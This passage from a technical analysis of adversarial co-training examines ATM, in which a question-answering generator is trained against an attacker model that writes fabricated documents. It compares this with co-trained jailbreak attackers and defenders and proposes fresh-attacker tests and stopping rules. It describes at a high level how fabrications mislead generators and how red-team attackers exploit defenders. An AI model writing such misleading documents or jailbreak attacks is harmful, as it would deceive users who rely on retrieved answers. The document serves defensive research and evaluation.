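| Attacker writes plain documents | Succeeds | Fails |

If the attacker starts with detailed documents, the generator's best reply is to distrust detailed documents. The attacker then switches to plain ones, the generator switches to distrusting those, and the attacker returns to detailed ones. This cycle repeats every four moves, or two rounds, and never stops, because in each cell of the table one of the two models does better by switching.

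The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither model gains by changing alone. At the equilibrium, the attacker picks a style at random with even odds, and the generator picks which style to distrust in the same way. Each style then succeeds half the time, so the attacker gains nothing by favoring either. Best replies never reach this mixture because a best reply is always one style or the other, but their average over a full cycle matches it.

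Best replies still go through the same four cells when one style is more effective than the other. Suppose that a trusted fabrication misleads the generator 80% of the time if it is detailed and 40% if it is plain, and that a distrusted one never does. At the new equilibrium, the generator distrusts detailed documents two thirds of the time, and the attacker writes them only a third of the time, even though they are more misleading when trusted.

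This cycle happens only because the generator judges documents by their style. If it compared each claim with the other documents, neither style would work and the attacker would gain nothing by switching between them. Circling in a real system may therefore indicate that the generator has learned to detect style instead of checking claims.

### The same game in small steps

Gradient training changes a model a little at a time. Let $y$ be how far the attacker leans towards detailed documents, with negative values for plain ones, and let $x$ be how much more the generator trusts detailed documents than plain ones. The attacker's gain is

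$$f(x,y)=xy$$

The attacker changes $y$ to raise $f$, the generator changes $x$ to lower it, and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. The slope of $f$ is $x$ for the attacker and $y$ for the generator. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$y\leftarrow y+0.1x,\qquad x\leftarrow x-0.1y$$

Suppose training starts at $x=1$ and $y=0$. If both models update at the same time, each using the other's old value, the first step moves them to $x=1$ and $y=0.1$. Each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by exactly 1.01, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step. One lap takes about 63 steps, so the models spiral outward, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37% per lap.

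ATM's models take turns, which is better. The attacker moves to $y=0.1$, and the generator responds to that new value by moving to $x=0.99$. With alternating steps, the quantity $x^2+y^2+0.1xy$ never changes, so the path is a slightly squashed circle. The distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so the models never reach it.

A damping term pulls each number back towards zero. With a damping of 0.1, the attacker's slope becomes $x-0.1y$ and the generator's becomes $y+0.1x$. The circle then shrinks by 1% a step.

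| Updates | Change in distance per step | Distance after one lap (63 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | +0.5% | 1.37 |
| Alternating | None on average | 1.00 |
| Alternating, both models damped | −1% | 0.53 |
| Alternating, only the attacker damped | −0.5% | 0.73 |

The KL penalty that keeps ATM's attacker close to the original Mistral acts like this damping. Suppose Mistral writes detailed documents half the time. The KL divergence from it is 0.020 for an attacker that writes them 60% of the time and 0.082 for one that writes them 70% of the time. Doubling the distance from Mistral makes the penalty about four times as large, so the pull back grows roughly in proportion to the distance, as the damping term does. ATM's generator has no such damping, because its KL penalty compares its answers on two lists and not with an earlier version of itself. The last row of the table suggests that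 damping one model can be enough, although it takes longer.

Damping also changes where the models settle, because the reference model is usually not at the equilibrium. Suppose Mistral leans towards detailed documents, at $y=1$, and the damping pulls the attacker there instead of to zero. The models then settle at $y=0$ and $x=-0.1$, so the generator slightly distrusts detailed documents. With a damping of 1, $x$ would be −1. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves a general version for one family of learning rules in games like poker, where players can't see everything. Without changes to the rewards, the players keep coming back near their starting point. With certain changes, they converge to a slightly modified equilibrium. The paper also shows how to recover the original equilibrium if that equilibrium gives every option some probability.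 In the toy game, moving the reference to $y=0$ after the models settle does this. In ATM, however, a moving reference would let the attacker's text drift.

### What the theorems cover

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proved similar results for a tiny generative adversarial network. The generator outputs a single number, the real data are always zero, and the detector has one adjustable slope for telling them apart. When the two networks update simultaneously, their distance from the equilibrium grows from every starting point and for every step size. When they take turns, the distance neither grows nor shrinks near the equilibrium if the steps are small enough, and in experiments the networks moved in stable circles. Adding a penalty to the detector alone leads to convergence.

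Mescheder and colleagues also extended the convergence result to larger networks. It holds if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The image-producing network must also be able to reproduce the real data exactly, and the detecting network must be able to detect any deviation from that data.

The result on alternating steps holds for a class of zero-sum games studied by Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. In these games, each player picks a list of numbers, which can be arbitrarily large or small, and a payoff matrix combines the two lists. When the players take turns updating their numbers and their steps aren't too large, they stay within a bounded region but keep away from the equilibrium. From almost every starting point, they return as close as you like to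 where they began, infinitely often. These results hold even if one player takes larger steps than the other.

These theorems don't cover two language models. The proof by Bailey and colleagues needs each player's gain to be a linear function of its own parameters, and a language model's loss is not linear in its weights. The convergence result of Mescheder and colleagues only applies near an equilibrium, and nobody knows whether a chat model and a writer of false documents start near one. ATM's two models are also trained on different objectives, so one's gain isn't the other's loss. One ATM round is neither a small step nor a full best response, since each model goes through the whole training set before the other is updated. The theorems show that circling can happen without any fault in the training code, but not whether it happens in ATM.

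### Cycling and forgetting

A generator can also forget an old defence that does not conflict with the new one. If round 2 contains only plain fabrications, training no longer rewards the generator for resisting detailed ones, and the updates may overwrite that ability. In cycling, by contrast, learning the new defence undoes the old one, as in the game with two styles, where the generator can distrust only one style.

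Forgetting and conflicting defences both lower accuracy on old fabrications, but developers can tell them apart. Suppose the generator answers 80% of questions correctly despite detailed fabrications after round 1, but only 60% after it trains on plain ones in round 2. Developers could repeat round 2 with both styles in each batch. If accuracy is then close to 80% on both, the generator had forgotten its earlier defence. If every gain on plain documents still lowers accuracy on detailed ones, the two defences conflict, and the generator needs a better way of judging documents or perhaps more capacity.

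Forgetting can start a cycle as well, and ATM is exposed to this because it starts each round with no stored fabrications.

### What co-trained language models show

The best evidence on these dynamics comes from three systems that co-train language models. One writes scientific text, the other two work on chatbot safety, and none of the three trains on fabricated documents.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning. A writer model produces text, and a judge model estimates the probability that the text comes from a set of real examples. That probability is the writer's only reward. The writer corresponds to ATM's attacker, and the judge to its generator. In the largest experiment, Qwen3 32B wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals, given their titles, and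 a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the judge.

The judge's accuracy on the writer's current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed abstracts from earlier in training stayed high. Bou and colleagues explain that a new feature fools the judge only until the judge adapts, even if the writer keeps using it. The two models are unlikely to have been only going round in circles, because the writer also improved by outside measures. Five other language models had to pick the generated abstract from a pair of one real and one generated. They were wrong at most 4% of the time before the writer's training and about 35% at the end. Human experts were wrong 44% of the time before and 55% after.

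However, the high accuracy on old abstracts is weak evidence of what would happen without replay, because the judge had practised on them. A third of each of its training batches consisted of replayed abstracts and their real counterparts. The old abstracts also came only from the writer's last 500 batches, in a run set up for 5,000 steps, so the judge could have forgotten much older tricks without this measure showing it.

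In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes prompts meant to get harmful answers from a chatbot, the defender. Both train with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this kind of co-training and used DPO instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not have this problem, as both models' rewards fluctuated while they adapted to each other but settled after about 500 steps.

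GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which might explain the earlier instability. Rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 give the last output the same advantage, 1.73, as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If almost every attack fails, GRPO can therefore amplify differences that are only noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also ignores the size of the gap between two outputs.

The training recipe in *Learning to Attack and Defend* has three safeguards. It trains the attacker alone against a fixed model first, then alternates between training the two models every ten steps, and it normalises each type of reward separately before adding them up. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one safeguard at a time and measured how often attacks from three prompt sets succeeded. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs of 300 steps.

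| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added without separate normalisation | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Turns of one step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| No attacker warm-up | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The full recipe has the best average in every column, but the runs varied so much that most of the differences could be due to chance. All the variants were stable, so the experiment doesn't show that any one safeguard prevents instability. They all kept a KL penalty towards a frozen reference for both models, so their stability is consistent with the toy game, but nobody tested the recipe without the penalty.

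Stable training didn't guarantee a strong defender. With attackers of the same size, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against the GRPO defender and 8.5% of the time against the DPO defender that Paulus and colleagues trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is partly because their attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. Two methods that encourage more varied word choices didn't solve this. An attacker that repeats one trick at a time can also make the defender forget how to resist others, because it sees little else while that trick lasts.

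Self-RedTeam, which Paulus and colleagues used as a baseline, uses one model for both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at the equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer with a negative score, the attacker would gain by always sending that prompt, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it might not, for example because the two roles cycle.

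Liu and colleagues describe the defender as improving steadily while the attacks succeed less and less. Their training curves average three runs, though, so swings that happened at different times in each run would partly cancel out. Training the model in both roles took 44–48% longer than training it only as a defender on a fixed set of attacks. For Qwen2.5 14B, with ordinary supervised examples mixed in to preserve its conversational quality, self-play lowered the success of WildJailbreak attacks from 50.5% to 37.2%. On DAN, the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

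Using one model in both roles saves memory, but every update that improves its attacks also changes the weights it uses to defend. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the two roles' scores separately. Using a single model would suit ATM less well, because the model that answers users' questions would also have been trained to write misinformation.

### Remedies

Freezing one of the models would stop the circling, but the other then tends to overfit to it. Bou and colleagues trained a writer against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told that the real abstracts were biomedical. The writer's reward kept rising, and by the end 125 of its 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks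 in self-play.

Replaying old fabrications is probably the best remedy to try first in ATM, since the attacker has already written them and text takes little storage. If each question has five fabrications, two could come from earlier rounds, so the prompts would stay the same length and the attacker would write fewer new documents. When half the fabrications are detailed and half are plain, a generator that distrusts one style still accepts the other half, so it gains more from checking what the documents claim.

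Replay helps more with forgetting than with cycling. In the game $f(x,y)=xy$, suppose the generator responds to the average of the attacker's current position and its position ten steps earlier. With alternating steps, the two players then spiral outward by almost 2% a step, because the generator is partly reacting to where the attacker used to be. So it seems wise to draw most of each batch from the current attacker and to keep the KL penalty.

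Developers can also keep past attackers as a population to draw from in each round. Stored documents cover only the questions they were written for, and the generator may learn to recognise them, while an old attacker can write new documents for new questions. With three rounds there would be only a few attackers to store, and they could share the writing, so the extra compute would be small. Training the attacker against several past generators could also help, because a lie that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of the latest one. Liu and colleagues cite work on prompt injection that used populations, but none of the three systems above tested one.

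A similar idea is to average a model's weights over recent updates. In the toy game, the average position over a lap is close to the equilibrium, even though the models never reach it. Bou and colleagues calculate the writer's reward with a slowly moving average of the judge, so that the reward changes smoothly, and Paulus and colleagues found averaged copies very important in their system. The toy game only partly explains why this works, because averaging a language model's weights is not the same as averaging its behaviour.

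An attacker warm-up solves a different problem, a one-sided start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. Almost every attack then gets the same low score, and neither model learns much from it. ATM also starts with an untrained attacker, but its first fabrications already mislead the generator, so a warm-up is probably less necessary. A stronger attacker may help more than a warm-up. When a defender of the same size trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion one, WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded 21.2% of the time instead of 31.7%.

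Updating one model more often than the other doesn't prevent circling by itself. In the toy game, four generator updates for every attacker update only halve the number of rounds in a lap. Mescheder and colleagues also tried different learning speeds for the two networks in their small example, and this didn't help them converge. The circling continues because, without damping, the generator has no best value of $x$ to reach. It always gains by moving further from the attacker's side, and has to reverse direction whenever $y$ changes sign.

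Unequal rates and damping can together prevent circling. Suppose the generator has a damping of 1 and trains to completion after each attacker step. It then settles at $x=-y$, and the attacker's next step shrinks $y$ by 10%, so the models approach the equilibrium directly.

The update rate can also depend on which model is ahead. Bou and colleagues skip the judge's update while its recent accuracy on current abstracts is above 75%, for at most 50 updates in a row, so that the writer always has some chance of earning a reward. The equivalent in ATM would be to skip the generator's update and train the attacker again when the fabrications hardly lower the generator's accuracy.

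## When training settles, and how to tell

After several rounds of co-training, the generator's scores usually stop rising, and papers tend to call this convergence. The word covers four different outcomes, which can look much the same on a plot of scores.

| Outcome | What has happened | What a newly trained attacker would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Neither model can do better by changing alone | No more than the current attacker |
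| Stable cycle | Both models keep returning to earlier strategies | More, with an old attack that the generator no longer resists |
| Exhausted attacker | The attacker finds no new lies, and the generator resists the ones it writes | More, with lies of another kind |
| Best validation score | The developer stopped at the round that scored highest on held-out questions | Unknown |

Suppose the generator answers 80% of questions correctly against the current attacker in rounds 4, 5 and 6. At an equilibrium, no other attacker of the same kind could lower this accuracy. If the attacker has only run out of new attacks, a different one might lower it to 50%. Accuracy could also stay at 80% during a cycle in which the generator forgets one defence for each new one it learns. Stopping at the best validation score is a sensible way to choose which version to use, but it doesn't show whether training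 has reached an equilibrium.

### ATM's claim of convergence

Zhu and colleagues report, based on the generator's score after each round, that ATM's performance rises with training and converges "after at most 3 iterations". The table shows subspan match when each prompt contains five retrieved and five fabricated documents. The fabrications come from two sizes of Mixtral, a larger open model from the company that makes Mistral. PopQA is a question set that was not used in training.

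| Questions | Writer of the fabrications | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mixtral 8x7B | 49.7% | 53.1% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| TriviaQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 66.6% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| WebQuestions | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.8% | 47.6% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| PopQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 42.5% | 51.4% | 46.1% | 48.9% |
| Natural Questions | Mixtral 8x22B | 51.5% | 53.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
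| WebQuestions | Mixtral 8x22B | 45.3% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 45.6% |

With the smaller Mixtral, the score peaked in round 2 on the three sets used in training and in round 1 on PopQA. With the larger one, the Natural Questions score was still rising in round 3, while the WebQuestions score had been falling since round 1. Fabrications from Llama 3 70B gave the same two patterns. Zhu and colleagues also stopped at round 3, so we don't know whether any of these scores would have held in later rounds.

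The best evidence for the claim that training settles is the average score across the three training sets and PopQA, which goes from 51.4% to 54.7%, 55.5% and 55.4%. The average stayed flat in round 3 because scores on the three training sets fell while PopQA rose by 2.8 points. PopQA's changes were +8.9, −5.3 and +2.8, each after the first a little over half the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction. This pattern fits a damped cycle that would settle near 48%, but random variation between updates could produce the same numbers, and four measurements are too few to tell.

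Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of the variation between runs is unknown. On a test of 2,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of questions alone, and variation in training adds more. In the chatbot-safety work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, runs of the same recipe could differ by several points. With the smaller Mixtral, the falls in round 3 were between 0.4 and 1.7 points. These falls also depend on the measure. On Natural Questions, subspan match fell by 1.7 points but exact match by only 0.5, and on WebQuestions exact match rose slightly. A small change in the weight of the generator's KL penalty made the Natural Questions score rise in every round.

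Zhu and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, and they use round 2 as their example when they compare ATM with other methods. Picking a round by its test score inflates the result. If three rounds were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

These scores couldn't reveal an equilibrium anyway, because Mixtral's fabrications don't change in response to the generator. Better evidence comes from the generator's log loss on the gold answers when its prompt contains the ATM attacker's documents. A plot of the loss distributions in each round, separated into preferred and rejected documents, shows the losses growing as training goes on. If the attacker is still getting stronger, the game isn't at an equilibrium.

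However, some of this growth may come from the attacker drifting towards garbled text, which also raises the loss. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether one fixed generator scored all the documents or each round's generator scored that round's documents. If the generator was fixed, the growth shows only that the attacker improved, and if it changed, the growth shows that the attacker improved faster than the generator did. Either way, the plot doesn't support convergence in the game, and ATM's scores support at most the claim that stopping after two or three rounds was reasonable.

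### When the attacker runs out of useful lies

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of attacks that stop being useful for training. It trains a detector, which judges whether some passages support an answer, against a writer, which produces unsupported answers and corresponds to ATM's attacker. Both start from the same small model. The detector judges each of the writer's answers ten times, and the writer's reward is the share of judgments that accept the answer, or zero if all ten do. Two automatic checks test whether the answer is in fact unsupported. Without them, the writer learned to give correct answers, which the detector rightly accepted, and so received a high reward.

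Yang and colleagues found that after a single round, the writer's answers "quickly saturate" and give the detector little more to learn from. To test whether training the writer further was worthwhile, they ran a control in which the original, untrained model wrote the unsupported answers in both rounds and the detector received the same amount of training. The scores are averages over eleven tests of macro-F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms.

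| Writer of the unsupported answers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Writer trained against the detector | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

The untrained writer was almost as useful as the trained one in round 1, but in round 2 it lowered the detector's score by almost 10 points. Saturation alone should leave the score flat, because the detector learns nothing from examples it already gets right. The fall suggests that the detector overfitted to patterns in the original model's output. The fall was uneven, with a loss of 22 points on meeting summaries and less than 2 points on two of the other tests. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a single bad run could explain part of the fall.

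Training the writer kept improving the detector, but by less each round. On a separate benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter detector scored 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 after rounds 1, 2 and 3. A developer couldn't tell from these scores alone whether the detector or the writer was approaching its limit.

An attacker can succeed more often while its attacks become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a small chatbot in three runs of 12 rounds, with two attacker updates per round. After each update, Tava measured how much the attacks written for the same request differed in meaning. By the end of the three runs, this variety had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the untrained attacker's level, while the attacker's success rate against the original chatbot had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A rising success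 rate doesn't mean the generator is seeing a good range of attacks.

The narrowing also took time to appear. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66, and after round 4 the three fractions were still 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79. A run of three rounds, like ATM's, would probably have been too short to show it. Single measurements were unreliable, since one run recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava dates lasting narrowing from the first of three consecutive checkpoints that are clearly below 0.75. By that standard it began at updates 20 to 22, although the fractions first fell below 0.75 at updates 10 to 12.

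### Conditions that help training settle

A fixed anchor on the attacker, such as ATM's KL penalty, damps circling, as it does in the toy games. It also limits the range of lies the generator has to learn to resist, but the generator may then settle against a weak attacker.

If every list includes a supporting document, the generator has a strategy that works against any fabrication: finding the evidence. Without one, its best response depends on what the attacker is writing and what the generator has memorized, so it changes whenever the attacker does. ATM's lists include a supporting document only when the search finds one.

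A warmed-up generator starts the adversarial rounds with most of the ability it needs. ATM's warm-up raised subspan match on Natural Questions by 16.5 points, from 33.2% to 49.7%, while the first two adversarial rounds together added 8 points. Mescheder and colleagues' convergence theorem applies only near an equilibrium, and a competent generator is probably nearer to one than an untrained chat model. The switch to adversarial training can still cause trouble. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which trains detectors of machine-written text against an attacker, describes it as a common worry when training data are scarce. The paper's evidence of convergence is the two models' loss curves, but an attacker that had run out of new attacks could produce similar curves.

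Small updates keep either model from changing much before the other adapts. Tava trains on at most 512 attacks in each attacker update, and removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than 20% within one update. ATM's updates are much larger. However, a very low learning rate flattens the score curves even when training is far from settled, so a developer who sees flat scores should try one round with larger updates before concluding that training has settled.

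### Training a fresh attacker

The fresh-attacker test freezes the generator and trains a new attacker against it. The idea comes from game theory, in which the best response to a strategy is the opposing strategy that does it the most harm. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is

$$\delta(\pi)=v^*-v(\pi,b(\pi))$$

Here $v^*$ is what the player would get at an equilibrium, $b(\pi)$ is the best response to strategy $\pi$, and $v(\pi,b(\pi))$ is what the player gets against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that finding the exact best response requires going through every possible course of the game, which is impossible for a game as large as Go. But once one player is frozen, the other has an ordinary learning problem, so they train an opponent against the frozen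 player and use its results in place of the best response's.

The simplest check compares the generator's accuracy against its co-trained attacker with its accuracy against a newly trained one. If the generator answers 80% of questions correctly against the first and 65% against the second, the gap is 15 points. At equilibrium, the gap should be near zero, provided that the new attacker has the same reward and KL penalty as the co-trained one. It also makes sense to train another attacker with a weaker penalty to measure how the generator would cope with real misinformation.

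The gap can show that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because the fresh attacker may miss the best attack. Timbers and colleagues tested this in games where the worst case is known. Against an opponent that played at random, their trained attacker achieved 94% of the possible gain in Liar's Dice and 86% in a small version of poker. Against a player who always calls in Texas hold'em, it achieved only 69%, while a simple method based on poker knowledge achieved 99%. So it seems wise to try some hand-written attacks too. Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the attacker needs, because a chess player who loses only to one very clever line has the same exploitability as a weaker one who always resigns.

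The most thorough use of the test after alternating training is in the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo, a program stronger than any human, against an attacker for nine rounds. The attacker specialised in capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate levelled off, and the attacker then trained until it won most games or used up its compute budget. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against it, with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo.

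Each side could beat its opponents from all earlier rounds, so the models weren't cycling through the same strategies. The attacker did poorly against the latest KataGo in rounds 5, 6 and 8, but the ninth attacker beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had become stuck. Training would have looked converged if it had stopped at round 5, 6 or 8. The nine rounds did give some protection, since the new attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined eight times as many positions before each move. The ninth attacker still won 42% when KataGo searched far more than that.

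Similar tests give mixed results. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), simulated robots learned to resist one attacker, whose win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but newly trained attackers did at least as well as the original had. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), agents trained with three of the random seeds became robust and stayed robust against new attackers, while the others remained vulnerable. A single run can therefore make the training method look more or less effective than it is. An answer generator may have an easier task than KataGo, because it can compare a false claim with a supporting document.

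No published study seems to have run the test on a generator co-trained with a writer of fabricated documents. ATM's tests use fabrications from models that never trained against the generator. Xi and colleagues came closest, using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against fixed question-answering systems, some of which had defences. Studies of other defences often use weaker substitutes. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes its two tests as strong adaptive attacks, but they consist of paraphrasing by GPT-4 and rewriting by people. *GuardRAG* (2026) uses attacks that other researchers had released or described.

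The likely reason is the amount of compute required. In the Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. For ATM, the earlier example of 100,000 questions with five fabrications each required 1.5 million documents over three rounds. A fresh attacker that trains for three updates on 20,000 questions would write 300,000, a fifth of that, and three fresh attackers would write 900,000. Two methods spread out or reduce this work. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) trains new opponents against saved checkpoints, which shows whether exploitability falls during training. *ApproxED* (2023) trains approximate best responses alongside the players, which removes the need for a separate test, but an opponent trained this way may share the run's blind spots.

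### A stopping rule

A workable rule is to run the measurements that take little compute after every round, and to train fresh attackers only when those measurements stop improving. The developer should set the thresholds before training starts, because it is tempting to stop when the results happen to look good. Tava stopped training because its results had reached the target, so it presents its confidence intervals as only nominal.

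1. Set aside validation questions whose search results contain the answer. After each round, measure accuracy on clean lists, on lists with fabrications from two outside models, and on lists with the attacker's documents from the current round and every earlier one.
2. Run the first round three times with different random seeds, and take twice the standard deviation of the scores as the smallest gain that counts.
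3. Continue until two rounds in a row fail to beat the best average score on the outside models' fabrications by that amount. Stop early if clean accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and lower the KL weight or add clean examples before restarting.
4. Freeze the best version and train three fresh attackers against it, two from the original model with different seeds and one from the latest co-trained attacker.
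5. If the strongest of them lowers accuracy by less than 3 points more than the co-trained attacker does, stop. Otherwise, add its documents to the training and continue. If accuracy on earlier rounds' documents has fallen as well, replay those too.
6. After eight rounds, stop anyway, use the version that did best against the strongest attacker found, and publish the remaining gap.

The 2 points, 3 points and eight rounds are judgement calls, and a system that handles medical questions would need stricter ones. With a minimum gain of 2 points, ATM would have needed fresh attackers after round 3, judging by the average across its four question sets, because neither round 2 nor round 3 beat round 1 by that much. Judging by Natural Questions alone, it would have needed a fourth round.

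## How much co-training improves answers, and against which fabrications

In the main test of ATM, Zhu and colleagues gave each generator the five top-ranked search results and five fabrications that Mixtral 8x7B wrote from a prompt. On Natural Questions, ATM's best subspan match was 57.7%, compared with 50.5% for RetRobust and 49.8% for RAAT. ATM had only matched RAAT after its warm-up, so its lead came from the adversarial rounds.

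### ATM and RetRobust with three writers

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with fabrications from Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Each cell below gives the subspan match for RetRobust, then for ATM's best round.

| Questions | Fabrications from Mixtral 8x7B | From Mixtral 8x22B | From Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.5% / 57.7% | 58.6% / 57.5% | 52.3% / 49.2% |
| TriviaQA | 66.7% / 69.3% | 68.0% / 70.4% | 58.4% / 61.2% |
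| WebQuestions | 49.5% / 48.9% | 46.3% / 47.9% | 45.3% / 46.4% |

ATM is ahead in six of the nine comparisons if its best round is used for each, but the round 3 generator is ahead in only four. On PopQA, ATM scored between 46.1% and 51.4% depending on the round, and RetRobust scored 48.3%. RAAT, which Zhu and colleagues tested only on the smaller Mixtral's fabrications, scored 60.6% exact match on TriviaQA, against ATM's 59.8%.

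RetRobust has 13 billion parameters and ATM only 7 billion, which favours RetRobust. But ATM was trained on the kind of document used in the test, while RetRobust was trained on irrelevant documents. These results don't show which method would do better with the same base model and training documents.

The choice of model writing the fabrications also mattered about as much as the choice of method. On Natural Questions, RetRobust scored 8 points higher against fabrications from the larger Mixtral than against those from the smaller one, while ATM's best score barely changed. ATM led by 7 points in the main test but trailed by 1 point with the larger Mixtral and by 3 points with Llama 3.

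ATM's gains weren't limited to one family of models. Against fabrications from Meta's Llama 3, its best round scored 5.9 points above its warm-up score on Natural Questions, 6.1 on TriviaQA and 1.8 on WebQuestions, about the same average gain as with the two Mixtral models. The attacker and both Mixtral models come from the same company, so gains against Mixtral alone could have meant that the generator had only learned to discount the style of that company's models.

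### From zero to nine fabrications

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of fabrications from zero to nine among ten documents, and published the results only as a chart. ATM's score falls more slowly than the other methods' scores as fabrications increase, and it is the highest when there are many. With few fabrications, ATM scores about the same as the best of the other methods, so co-training doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy without fabrications much, or to have improved it.

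However, each extra fabrication in this test replaces a retrieved document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds the answer in its first result for 40% of questions and somewhere in its first ten for 80%. If nine fabrications replace all but the first result, a generator that relies only on its documents can answer at most 40% of questions. Any score above that must come from memory or guessing. The gradual fall in ATM's score may therefore reflect better memory as well as better resistance to false documents. Adding fabrications to a fixed set of retrieved documents would separate the two effects, but it would make the prompts longer.

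### How much the attacker's training contributes

Zhu and colleagues ran one ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They ran it for round 1 on Natural Questions and measured F1.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 55.7 |
| Round 1 without fabrications | 54.4 |
| Round 1 without shuffling | 56.7 |
| Round 1 in full | 58.9 |

A round of training without fabrications left the generator slightly worse than after the warm-up, which is good evidence that the gain doesn't come from extra training alone. Fabrications without shuffling added only 1 point, so fabrications and shuffling seem to work best together, possibly because unshuffled fabrications always appear in the same part of the list and the generator can learn to give documents there less weight. Each figure comes from a single run.

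But the ablation doesn't show that training the attacker helps, because the printed algorithm uses the original Mistral's fabrications in round 1.

To isolate the attacker's contribution, Zhu and colleagues would have needed a frozen-attacker control, in which the original Mistral writes new fabrications every round and the generator trains on them for the same number of rounds with the same loss. The loss matters because removing its KL term cut ATM's gain on Natural Questions by more than half, and developers can also use that term with static fabrications.

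ATM's score on Natural Questions rose by 4.7 points between rounds 1 and 2, but this gain doesn't measure the attacker's contribution either, because the score might have risen as much with a frozen attacker. It might also have fallen, as the performance of Yang and colleagues' hallucination detector did when they trained it for a second round on the original writer's output. In that case, training the attacker would have contributed more than 4.7 points.

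Zhu and colleagues also didn't test ATM against a fresh attacker trained on its final generator, and its accuracy against one would probably be lower than these scores.

### The frozen-attacker control in fake-news detection

The closest published control comes from work on fake news. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to tell real news articles from versions rewritten to include false claims. The detector is a small text classifier that reads each article together with three related stories from a news database. The language model that rewrites the articles has about 4 billion parameters and corresponds to ATM's attacker.

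After each round, the writer's prompt includes the detector's score, the words that influenced the detector most, and a language model's criticism of the rewrite. It can also include a rewrite that fooled the detector. The writer's weights change too, but only by one update on one example per round, so this method is closer to CARE's written criticism than to ATM's preference training.

Ma and colleagues compared RADAR with two controls in which the writer never adapts. One trains the detector on 2,500 fakes at once, and the other trains it on 500 new fakes in each of five rounds, the same schedule as RADAR. The scores are ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake. Guessing would score 50%.

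| Writer in training | Test fakes | Fixed writer, all at once | Fixed writer, five rounds | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
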